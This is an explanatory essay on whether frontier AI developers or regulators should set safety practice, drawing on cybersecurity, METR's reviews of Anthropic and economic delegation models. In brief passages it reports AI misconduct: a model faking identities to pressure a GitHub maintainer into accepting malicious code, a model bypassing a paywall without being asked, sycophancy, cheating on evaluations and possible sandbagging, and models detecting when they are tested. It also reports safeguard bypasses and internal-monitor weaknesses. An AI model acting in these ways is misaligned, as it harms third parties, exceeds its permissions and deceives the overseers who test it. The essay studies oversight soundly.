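# Who should set AI safety practice: developers' knowledge, regulators' enforcement, and the evidence from cybersecurity

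## The question and the four jobs it contains

Frontier AI safety practice is the work that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, do to find and reduce the dangers of those models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the best-known frontier developers. The work includes testing models, building safeguards into them, protecting them from theft and responding when something goes wrong. People disagree about who should decide what good practice is. Some think the developers should, because they understand their systems better than any government does. Others reply that a company with money at stake can't be trusted to judge its own practice.

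Lawmakers do not all define "frontier" models the same way. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies the term to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Definitions elsewhere may differ, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of American state bills with foreign rules, found continuing disagreement over key definitions and scope.

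Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, a written policy that names the dangers the company tests for and states what the company will do at each level of danger. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had one in May 2025. These documents mostly concern catastrophes: chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or a model that escapes its developer's control. They rely heavily on pre-release evaluations, which are tests of a model's capabilities that the developer runs before releasing the model to customers.

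A regulator is a public body with legal power to make rules for firms, demand information from them or penalize them, and often to do all three. Many public bodies that work on AI are not regulators. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for instance, publishes technical guidance but cannot fine a developer that ignores it.

### Four jobs

The question "Who should determine best practice?" covers four jobs. Somebody has to write the standard for what a developer ought to do, and somebody has to declare that a particular developer has met it. Somebody may also check that declaration, and somebody may penalise a developer that fell short or declared falsely.

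Other industries routinely give these jobs to different parties. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a NIST primer on how firms show that they meet requirements, describes the American arrangement for children's products. Independent laboratories do the testing, and the government enforces the requirements with civil and criminal penalties, surveillance of the market and of imports, and a recall system.

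So a person can consistently want developers to write the standard and regulators to punish failure, if they think developers have the knowledge for the first job and regulators have the authority for the second. Writing a good test for a dangerous capability takes close knowledge of the models, while imposing a penalty takes legal authority and some independence from the firm that will pay it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's law as roughly this kind of split, in which companies design and carry out their own risk management and government bodies gain the power to verify what the companies say about it.

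The jobs still depend on one another. If a developer's standard reads "we will test thoroughly for dangerous capabilities", a checker has little to check and a court has little to enforce. Whoever writes the standard therefore limits what the checker can find and what the regulator can punish. Carnahan and Phelps ask that standards be precise and contain objectively verifiable requirements. Anyone who favours splitting the jobs has to say how they would keep a developer from writing a standard too loose to violate.

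### Terms that are easy to confuse

Best practice, technical standard and legal duty differ in how firmly they bind. A best practice is what experienced people in a field currently regard as the best way to do something. It need not exist in any single document, and two experts may describe it differently. A technical standard is a document written by consensus and approved by a recognised body, according to the international definition that Carnahan and Phelps quote. Following it is normally voluntary. A legal duty comes from a law or regulation, and a firm that ignores it breaks the law. Trade lawyers also distinguish standards from legal duties. Course material from the Jean Monnet Program (2025) describes conformity with standards as voluntary and technical regulations as mandatory by nature.

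A practice can move from one category to another. A few developers began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, much of the field came to see this as a best practice, and California now requires it of the largest developers. Much of the argument over "who decides" is about the last step, when a practice becomes a legal requirement, since a developer may be content to follow a practice and still object to a regulator enforcing it.

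Another group of terms describes who vouches for the firm. Under self-regulation, the firms do all four jobs themselves. Self-certification is narrower. The firm formally declares that it meets a standard, which somebody else may well have written. In third-party certification, an outside assessor makes the declaration, and the firm usually pays the assessor. StandardsPortal's *Conformity assessment approaches*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute, says that the manufacturer, the buyer or an independent laboratory can do the testing, but reserves the word "certification" for a third party. By that usage, "self-certification" is a contradiction, and specialists prefer "supplier's declaration of conformity", but "self-certification" is the common term in cybersecurity. In government inspection, public officials examine the firm or its product themselves, as the US Department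 of Agriculture does with meat and poultry.

These names settle less than they seem to, because most of them fix only one or two of the four jobs.

| Arrangement | Writes the standard | Declares that it is met | Checks the declaration | Penalises failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The firm or its industry | The firm | The firm or its industry | The firm or its industry |
| Self-certification | Left open | The firm | Left open; often nobody | Left open |
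| Third-party certification | Left open; often a standards body | An outside assessor | The outside assessor, before signing | The assessor can withhold a certificate; anything more is left open |
| Government inspection | Usually a public authority | Left open | Public officials | Usually a public authority |

The open cells matter a good deal because self-certification goes by the same name whether or not a serious penalty backs it, and the penalty can determine whether it is suitable. Carnahan and Phelps say that a supplier's declaration generally suits cases where the consequences of failure are low, where suitable penalties exist, or where someone can pull a bad product off the market. A declaration carries no penalty by itself. Under the current international definition, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, a statement of conformity does not of itself provide any contractual or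 legal guarantee, so a legislature or a contract has to add the penalty.

Checking can also mean two different things. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the risks. A company can pass one and fail the other. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a safety standard for coffee pots that covers only the electrical cord. A pot can fully meet that standard and still have a dangerous heating element, which checking against the standard will not reveal.

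A regulator that can reject a developer's plan as too weak and require a better one is therefore helping to write the standard as well as checking the plan. People who say they want "only verification" from government should say whether that includes judging if a plan is adequate.

### One requirement through the four jobs

A requirement to test a new model, before release, for its ability to carry out cyberattacks leaves nearly every detail undecided. Somebody has to choose which kinds of attack to test, since finding an unknown flaw in a piece of software is different from breaking into a company's whole network. Somebody also has to decide how many attempts the model gets, with what tools and for how long. The terms need defining too, including whether a lightly retrained version counts as new and whether "release" includes use by the developer's own staff or early access for chosen customers.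 Finally, somebody has to decide what result is too dangerous and what happens if a model reaches it.

Suppose first that the developer does all four jobs. Its security team answers each of those questions, runs the test, and reports in a published summary that the model stayed below the company's threshold. The test may be excellent, because the people who wrote it know what the model is good at and can replace the tasks within days if they become too easy for it. But a reader of the summary cannot tell whether the test was demanding. And if the score comes out too high in the week of a launch, the company can raise its own threshold.

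**Writing the standard** means choosing the tasks and the threshold. If an outsider does this, every developer faces the same test, the scores are comparable, and nobody can change the threshold in launch week. But the outsider has to know enough to write a good test and has to keep it current.

The US government has taken on a version of this job. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models cross that threshold.

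Moving a job outside the developer does not guarantee independent scrutiny. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, leaving no outside expert to catch errors. People make a similar complaint about developers. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as assessors, because they do not depend on developers for money, and leaving the final decision with the agencies.

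**Declaring that it is met.** The test can stay the same while an independent evaluation firm, rather than the developer, signs the statement that the model passed. The firm can refuse to sign, but it needs access to the model and the test records early enough for a refusal to affect the launch. A legislature can also leave the declaration with the developer and give it more weight by punishing false statements, as California's SB 53 does.

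**Checking the declaration.** Homewood and colleagues describe outside checks of increasing depth, from organisation charts and published documents, through internal reports and staff interviews, to the company's monitoring systems and code. A checker who reads the records can catch a developer that never ran the cyberattack test, but needs access to the model itself to catch one that reported a falsely reassuring score because it ran the test badly, for example by giving the model poor tools or too little time.

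The Federal Register text allows the deeper kind of check. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

The public may also learn very little from an outside check. The White House finalised its voluntary AI safety tests in early August 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The official who announced this did not immediately say what the government would measure or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework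 for testing AI models remains hidden*). Although the government may have learned a lot from the tests, a hospital deciding whether to buy a model that month had no published framework to compare it with and would have had to take the developer's word, much as before.

**Penalising failure.** A developer that skips a voluntary test risks some embarrassment and perhaps the loss of a certificate. A regulator that can fine the developer or hold up the release can impose a penalty that the developer does not set. Executive Order 14409 stops well short of this, stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The federal arrangement therefore has a checker but no penalty for developers that do not take part.

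A law can also set penalties without providing a way to check compliance. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that California's penalties will reach only fairly egregious cases unless the law also requires outside verification. Likewise, a fine for skipping the cyberattack test deters little if nobody can tell that the developer skipped it.

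Some legislators want to close both gaps at the federal level. Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration in October 2026 to mandate safety standards and independent testing. Such a mandate would require developers to run the cyberattack test, which is now voluntary. It would not settle who chooses the tasks, so a developer could accept the requirement and still argue that its own engineers should write the test.

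### Why cybersecurity is a useful comparison

Frontier AI safety practice is only a few years old, so there is little direct evidence about which arrangement works. Cybersecurity has had decades, and it resembles frontier AI in the respects that matter most to the dispute. The work is technical, and written rules age quickly because attackers keep changing their methods. A firm knows its own network better than any visiting inspector does, which is the same advantage AI developers claim over regulators. Every form of checking has also been tried there: firms have signed their own declarations, paid outside assessors, and faced government investigators and penalties, sometimes within one programme, as in the US Defense Department's scheme for its contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The two fields also overlap, since keeping a model's files from thieves is ordinary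 security work. Homewood and colleagues point out that Anthropic already holds an outside certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

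## What developers know that regulators do not

The argument for letting developers decide their own safety practice rests on the advantage that any firm has over a visiting inspector. In steps, it runs:

1. Developers have access that outsiders lack. They hold a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), its training data, the logs of its use, and other models that they have not released.
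2. They employ many of the few people who know how to test such models and repair them.
3. Safety practice changes faster than lawmakers can amend a rule.
4. So developers will choose better safety practice than a regulator would.

This argument requires only that developers understand their models better than a regulator would and can act on new information sooner, even if they don't understand them well. The argument is stronger because tests of AI models quickly stop being useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities a model needs for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company document of the same name, Anthropic's best task-based tests in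 this area have saturated, meaning that models score too near the top for the tests to tell them apart. If a legislature had written one of those tests into law, every developer would now have to run a test that reveals little, using up the time of the few people who might otherwise find the next danger.

People in government, policy research and law support versions of this view. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Advocates of private governance, such as the policy writer Dean Ball, want government-licensed private expert bodies to set and apply the standards. Others want courts to defer to developers as they have deferred to doctors. Under the English test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*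 (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have accepted what the doctor did. The legal scholar Bryan Choi has argued for treating software developers as professionals in a similar way.

Ball and Choi rely much more on expertise than on access. Neither would leave the decision to the individual company, even though that company holds the weights and the logs. Step 4 also works only if developers want the safest practice, and their incentives may not support that.

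### Three kinds of knowledge

"Knowledge" in this argument covers facts about a particular model, skill at testing and fixing models, and judgement about how dangerous a model is to other people. Developers are further ahead of regulators in some of these than in others.

Developers have far more facts than regulators do. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the company's rate of progress had not changed, but that this argument fails once the unreleased models are included. Facts are also the easiest knowledge to share, since a company can send an outsider a table of scores or a log file in minutes. Companies hold back mainly because competitors could learn from the material. That is a good reason not to publish it, but a weaker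 reason to withhold it from an agency that can keep it confidential.

Skill is harder to hand over because it belongs to people, but outsiders already have much of it. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with AI automating research. The reviewers agreed that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of catastrophe by that route, but they did not think Anthropic's evidence established this. The company had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and too coarse a set of answers, and had counted one missing response as a negative one. Finding those faults took training in research methods more than access to the model's weights. METR also recruits from the same pool as the developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of a later METR project, mentions that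 one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. Outsiders cannot fix the problems they find, however, because only someone who controls the model can retrain it or change its safeguards.

Developers' knowledge advantage is smallest in judging the danger their models pose to others. A developer can find out whether its model can break into a common kind of hospital software. But the resulting harm depends on how many hospitals run the unpatched version, who wants to attack them and how fast they could recover. Hospitals and intelligence agencies know more about this than an AI company does, so the developer has to get the information from them, and some of it is classified. Knowing what the model can do also doesn't settle how much risk patients ought to bear.

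### How well developers know their own systems

A model's behaviour comes from training, not line-by-line programming, so the developer has to run tests to find out what the model does.

Those tests can miss things that users notice within days. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users and went along with their bad ideas. It began withdrawing the update a few days later. OpenAI reported in May that its automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases was specifically for sycophancy.

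*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a simpler failure. A classifier, a filter meant to catch dangerous requests or answers, had an eleven-month gap that the company did not notice at the time. The company then raised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Whether a company's own filter is switched on and covers what it should is a basic fact about its system, the kind of fact on which developers have their clearest advantage according to step 1.

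Testing gets harder still when a model can tell that it is being tested, because its score may then describe only how it behaves in tests. Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.92 for the human comparison group. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that study. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says its argument is limited in part because this awareness may be more prevalent, and its models' hidden capabilities stronger, than it believes.

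Developers have ways to check whether a test score can be trusted, and can share them with others. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about how it had trained and prepared the model. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) calls this list an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

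In two of these cases the developer was sincere but wrong, which is a reason not to treat a developer's word as sufficient evidence about its own systems. But none of the cases shows that a regulator would have done better. An agency with the same tests would presumably have missed the flattery too.

### What government testers have found

Britain and the United States have built their own technical teams rather than rely only on developers' word about frontier models. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), in 2023. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) point out in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that it did so while declining to regulate the development of frontier models. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Both began as testers that depend on developers' consent for access.

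With developers' consent, outside testers have found security flaws that the developers had missed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had discovered two in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker could have used them to take over the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is much as one would expect if skill at finding flaws is separate from the ability to fix them.

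AISI has tested more widely. By December 2025 it had evaluated over 30 models and had found a way around the safeguards of every system it attacked, though the attacks were getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general method of extracting biological-weapons help from one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. A single developer would struggle to make that kind of comparison, because it cannot normally study its rivals' unreleased safeguards.

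Outside testing also has risks. During an AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real maintainer on GitHub, a software-sharing site, into approving malicious code. Anthropic disclosed the episode, which Bot Mutiny reported, and AISI said its investigations had not found evidence of real-world harm. The test revealed behaviour worth knowing about, but it involved someone who had not agreed to take part.

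The American government has recently had access to models before their public release. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI limited its first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July 2026. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities.

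Britain committed an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became AISI, which had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Congress gave CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year. Either institute can examine a few models closely, but would struggle to follow every change that several developers make in a month. How much outsiders know therefore depends partly on how much governments choose to spend.

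### METR's assessments of Anthropic

How much an outsider learns also depends on the terms of access, and METR worked at Anthropic under several sets of terms within a few months of 2026. For its check of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, METR (2026) relied mostly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own on the model, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed no conclusions.

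Anthropic gave METR far more access for a third project, which examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may develop dangerous capabilities before its safeguards are ready. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time evaluators at the company, where they interviewed about fifteen employees. The evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, the company's own estimates of how much AI was helping, and its forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

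METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the calculation uses a single score that combines many benchmarks. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

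That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. The overall judgement of "about twice" is therefore based partly on evidence other than the benchmarks, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. METR said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

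METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80 per cent of it. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much was due to AI. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Staff could work twelve times faster while the company's models improved twice as fast, because experiments still have to wait for training runs and many ideas fail. So even the people closest to the system could not simply report how much AI had contributed, and somebody had to assemble the data and work it out.

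#### What the August report left out

METR used the same access to check what Anthropic had told the public in August. The public report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR wrote, in a passage quoted by Chan and Huamani, that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

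Strictly speaking, 1.97 is below the threshold of two in Anthropic's safety framework. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, read the later assessment as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models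 and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

#### What the public could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and published a table of the kinds of material missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

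Anthropic also dropped one planned check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion about how the company divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. Bot Mutiny adds that METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

In eleven weeks, a small outside team reached conclusions about Anthropic that one of the company's founders largely shared, and identified a public statement that gave readers too low an impression. This is strong evidence against the premise that outsiders cannot know. The assessment is a much weaker model for routine oversight, because Anthropic chose the assessor, could refuse requests and decided what the public would read.

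### Models used only inside the company

Regulators know least about models that a company uses but never releases. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) calls this internal deployment, meaning that a working system is available only within the organisation that built it. Outsiders can learn about a released model without the developer's help, through customer complaints, researchers' tests and press coverage, but they have none of these sources for an internal model. Internal models may also be riskier to run, because companies often use "helpful-only" versions trained to comply with any request, and may let internal models read private code or start training runs, which no outside customer could do.

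Failures inside an AI company can still affect people outside it. Anthropic confirmed that Claude, while working on an internal statistics project, had bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia without being asked to. The company said Claude had not accessed any individual voter's records.

Existing rules cover such use unevenly. Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026, including New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

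| Law or bill | Does it reach purely internal models? | What the authority can learn | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Apparently, when a company puts a system into service for its own use; there is a narrow exemption for scientific research | Mainly a high-level safety framework, plus reports of serious incidents | The company decides which changes are big enough to need a new assessment |
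| California SB 53 | Yes | Quarterly summaries about internal use; incident reports within 15 days | Key terms such as "extensively" have no definition; there is no independent verification |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, within New York | Similar summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; a register of developers | The register names companies but not their internal systems |
| Federal bill | No enforcement before external release | Code, data and weights, on request | The regulator must already know which company to ask |

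Several of these rules assume that a product has a version and a launch date. A company can retrain an internal model continuously and connect it to other systems, so there may be no obvious day to assess it. The voluntary federal tests have a related weakness, because their timing depends on a release to trusted partners and a model kept inside the company has no such release.

Kwon and Casper describe the underlying problem as circular, because a regulator needs information to start an inquiry and an inquiry to get the information. They contrast AI with nuclear power, where inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time.

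Some companies have started to fill the gap voluntarily. Anthropic's August report covered an unreleased system called Model 2, though Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's coverage stopped at 15 July. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the nonprofit METR, assessed the risks of AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Later in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected live systems, but METR had not verified this.

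In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported giving them access similar to an employee's. With that access, evaluators could see internal models soon after staff began using them. A regulator would learn what the evaluators saw only if the terms of their access let them report it, and would learn nothing from them about a company that had not invited them in.

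## Why knowing best does not settle who decides

A developer could know everything about its models and still choose worse safety practices than a regulator would. The claim that developers will choose better because they know more assumes that they will also act in the interests of the people who bear the risk. Critics reject this assumption because most of the harm would fall on outsiders, because competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage, and because technical skill does not give anyone the authority to decide how much risk other people should bear.

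### Harm to outsiders and pressure from rivals

Suppose a developer could cut the chance of an accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent by delaying a release for a month. The accident would cost people outside the company $10 billion, so the delay is worth $100 million to them. It would cost the company $60 million in lost sales. Counting everyone's interests, the company should wait. But if it expects to pay for only a quarter of the damage, waiting saves it just $25 million, less than the lost sales, so it releases the model. It would do so even if it knew every figure exactly. The gap between the damage and what the company pays widens for very large accidents, because a company cannot lose more than it owns.

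Competition makes waiting harder still, because a company that would gladly wait if its rivals did may refuse to wait alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build a powerful AI, where each can go faster by skimping on safety. Adding teams can raise the danger, and the danger also rises as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. The model is very simple, but its result gives a reason to doubt that developers' knowledge is a safeguard in itself.

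Developers have acknowledged competitive pressure in their own policies. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* argues against leaving such decisions to competing companies, because their safety choices may become "reactive and strategic".

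### Acceptable risk as a question of values

A developer's testers might establish that releasing a model adds one chance in ten thousand a year of a serious attack on a city's water supply. They can't determine by further testing whether that risk is worth taking to find new drugs sooner. That depends on how people weigh poisonings against cures, and on whether it matters that the people at risk never agreed to it and won't share the profits. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to think that being right about a question gives someone the right to decide it for others.

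Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists make value judgements whenever they decide how much evidence is enough, since the two possible mistakes hurt different people. A tester who wrongly passes a dangerous model harms outsiders, while one who wrongly fails a harmless model hurts the company and its customers. A legislature therefore cannot pick an acceptable level of risk and leave engineers a purely technical task. Defenders of developers can reply to their critics that facts and values are hard to separate, but this helps the critics more. If Douglas is right, a company that sets its own pass mark is already making decisions about other people's safety, perhaps without noticing.

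The objection doesn't by itself justify leaving the decision to a regulator either. Nobody elects an agency's technical staff, and an American agency does not answer to people in Lagos or Jakarta who may bear the same risk. Still, American voters can replace the legislators who set the agency's limits, but not a company's board. They may also want more caution than the companies have shown. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

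### Why developers might be careful anyway

Developers do have reasons to protect outsiders. An accident can ruin a company's reputation. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September 2026 over safety concerns. But reputation gives a company much less reason to be careful with an internal model whose failures nobody outside will hear about.

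Courts can make a company pay for harm that it would otherwise ignore. In the example of the month's delay, a company that expected to pay for all the damage would wait. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. When claims are unpredictable, a company cannot tell which precautions a court would expect, so it has a weaker reason to take any particular one. Courts also act only after somebody has suffered harm.

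Customers and staff exert pressure sooner. A bank can change suppliers if its AI agent leaks its records, but bystanders whose systems the agent attacks lack this leverage because they aren't customers. Many people who work at AI companies worry about the dangers, and their skills make them hard to replace. They can object, resign or warn the public, but whether their objections change anything depends on the company's executives.

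Defenders of developers also complain that critics compare a self-interested company with an ideal regulator. Real officials get blamed for accidents but get little blame when a delay prevents the discovery of a medicine, so they may be too cautious. They may instead favour the industry. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a pattern economists call regulatory capture.

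AI companies have the means to attempt regulatory capture. The Straits Times reported that people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations to MAGA Inc., a committee supporting President Trump, in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave the committee $25 million. Developers also propose the terms of their own regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a complete federal framework that one frontier developer published the day after the June executive order. The framework would write state laws such as California's SB 53 into federal law and bar the states from going further. Neither the donations nor the framework proves capture, and the framework would also strengthen CAISI, the federal government's team of model testers.

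Regulatory capture is a weak reason to prefer self-regulation. If developers fully control a regulator, the public gets roughly what developers would have chosen without one, plus perhaps some rules that keep out new competitors. An overcautious regulator is the more serious concern, because it could leave the public worse off than having no regulator.

### A model of delegation

Economists have studied when someone who lacks information should leave a decision to someone who has it but wants something different. Bengt Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984) set out the standard version of the problem, in which the uninformed side decides how much freedom to give the informed side. In AI safety, the uninformed side is a government acting for the public and the informed side is a developer.

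Let the right amount of risk for a new model be a number θ (theta) between 0 and 1. At 0 the developer should not release the model at all, and at 1 it should release the model without restrictions. Every value is equally likely, and only the developer learns which is right. If the amount of risk actually taken is y, the public loses (y − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The developer wants to take θ + b, where b is how much more risk it wants than the public does. The table gives the public's average loss for a moderate and a large b.

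| Arrangement | b = 0.2 | b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The government sets a fixed rule without information | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| The government asks the developer, then decides | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| The developer decides alone | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| The developer decides, below an enforced cap of 1 − b | 0.029 | 0.075 |

Under a **fixed rule**, the government's best guess is the middle, 0.5. Its average loss is the variance of θ, 1/12 or about 0.083. The developer's bias makes no difference because the developer has no say.

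Asking the developer first helps the government less than one might hope. If the government believed whatever it heard, a developer that knew the right amount was 0.5 would report 0.7. The government expects this and discounts the report, so precise reports are useless. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that only vague messages can be believed. With b = 0.2, the developer can credibly tell the government only whether θ is below or above 0.1, and the government then chooses the middle of that range, 0.05 or 0.55. A developer that knows θ is exactly 0.1 wants 0.3, which is equally far from both, so developers on either side of that point have no reason to lie. The average loss is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or 0.061. With b = 0.4, the developer would always send whichever message led to more risk, so the government learns nothing and uses the fixed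 rule.

**Full delegation.** The developer always takes b too much, so the loss is b². For b = 0.2 this is better than asking, because the error is small and constant and the decision uses everything the developer knows. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) showed that, in general, delegating a decision beats asking for advice when the two sides want nearly the same thing. In this example, delegation also beats the fixed rule until b reaches about 0.29. Above that, the fixed rule is better, even though the government sets it without knowing anything about the model.

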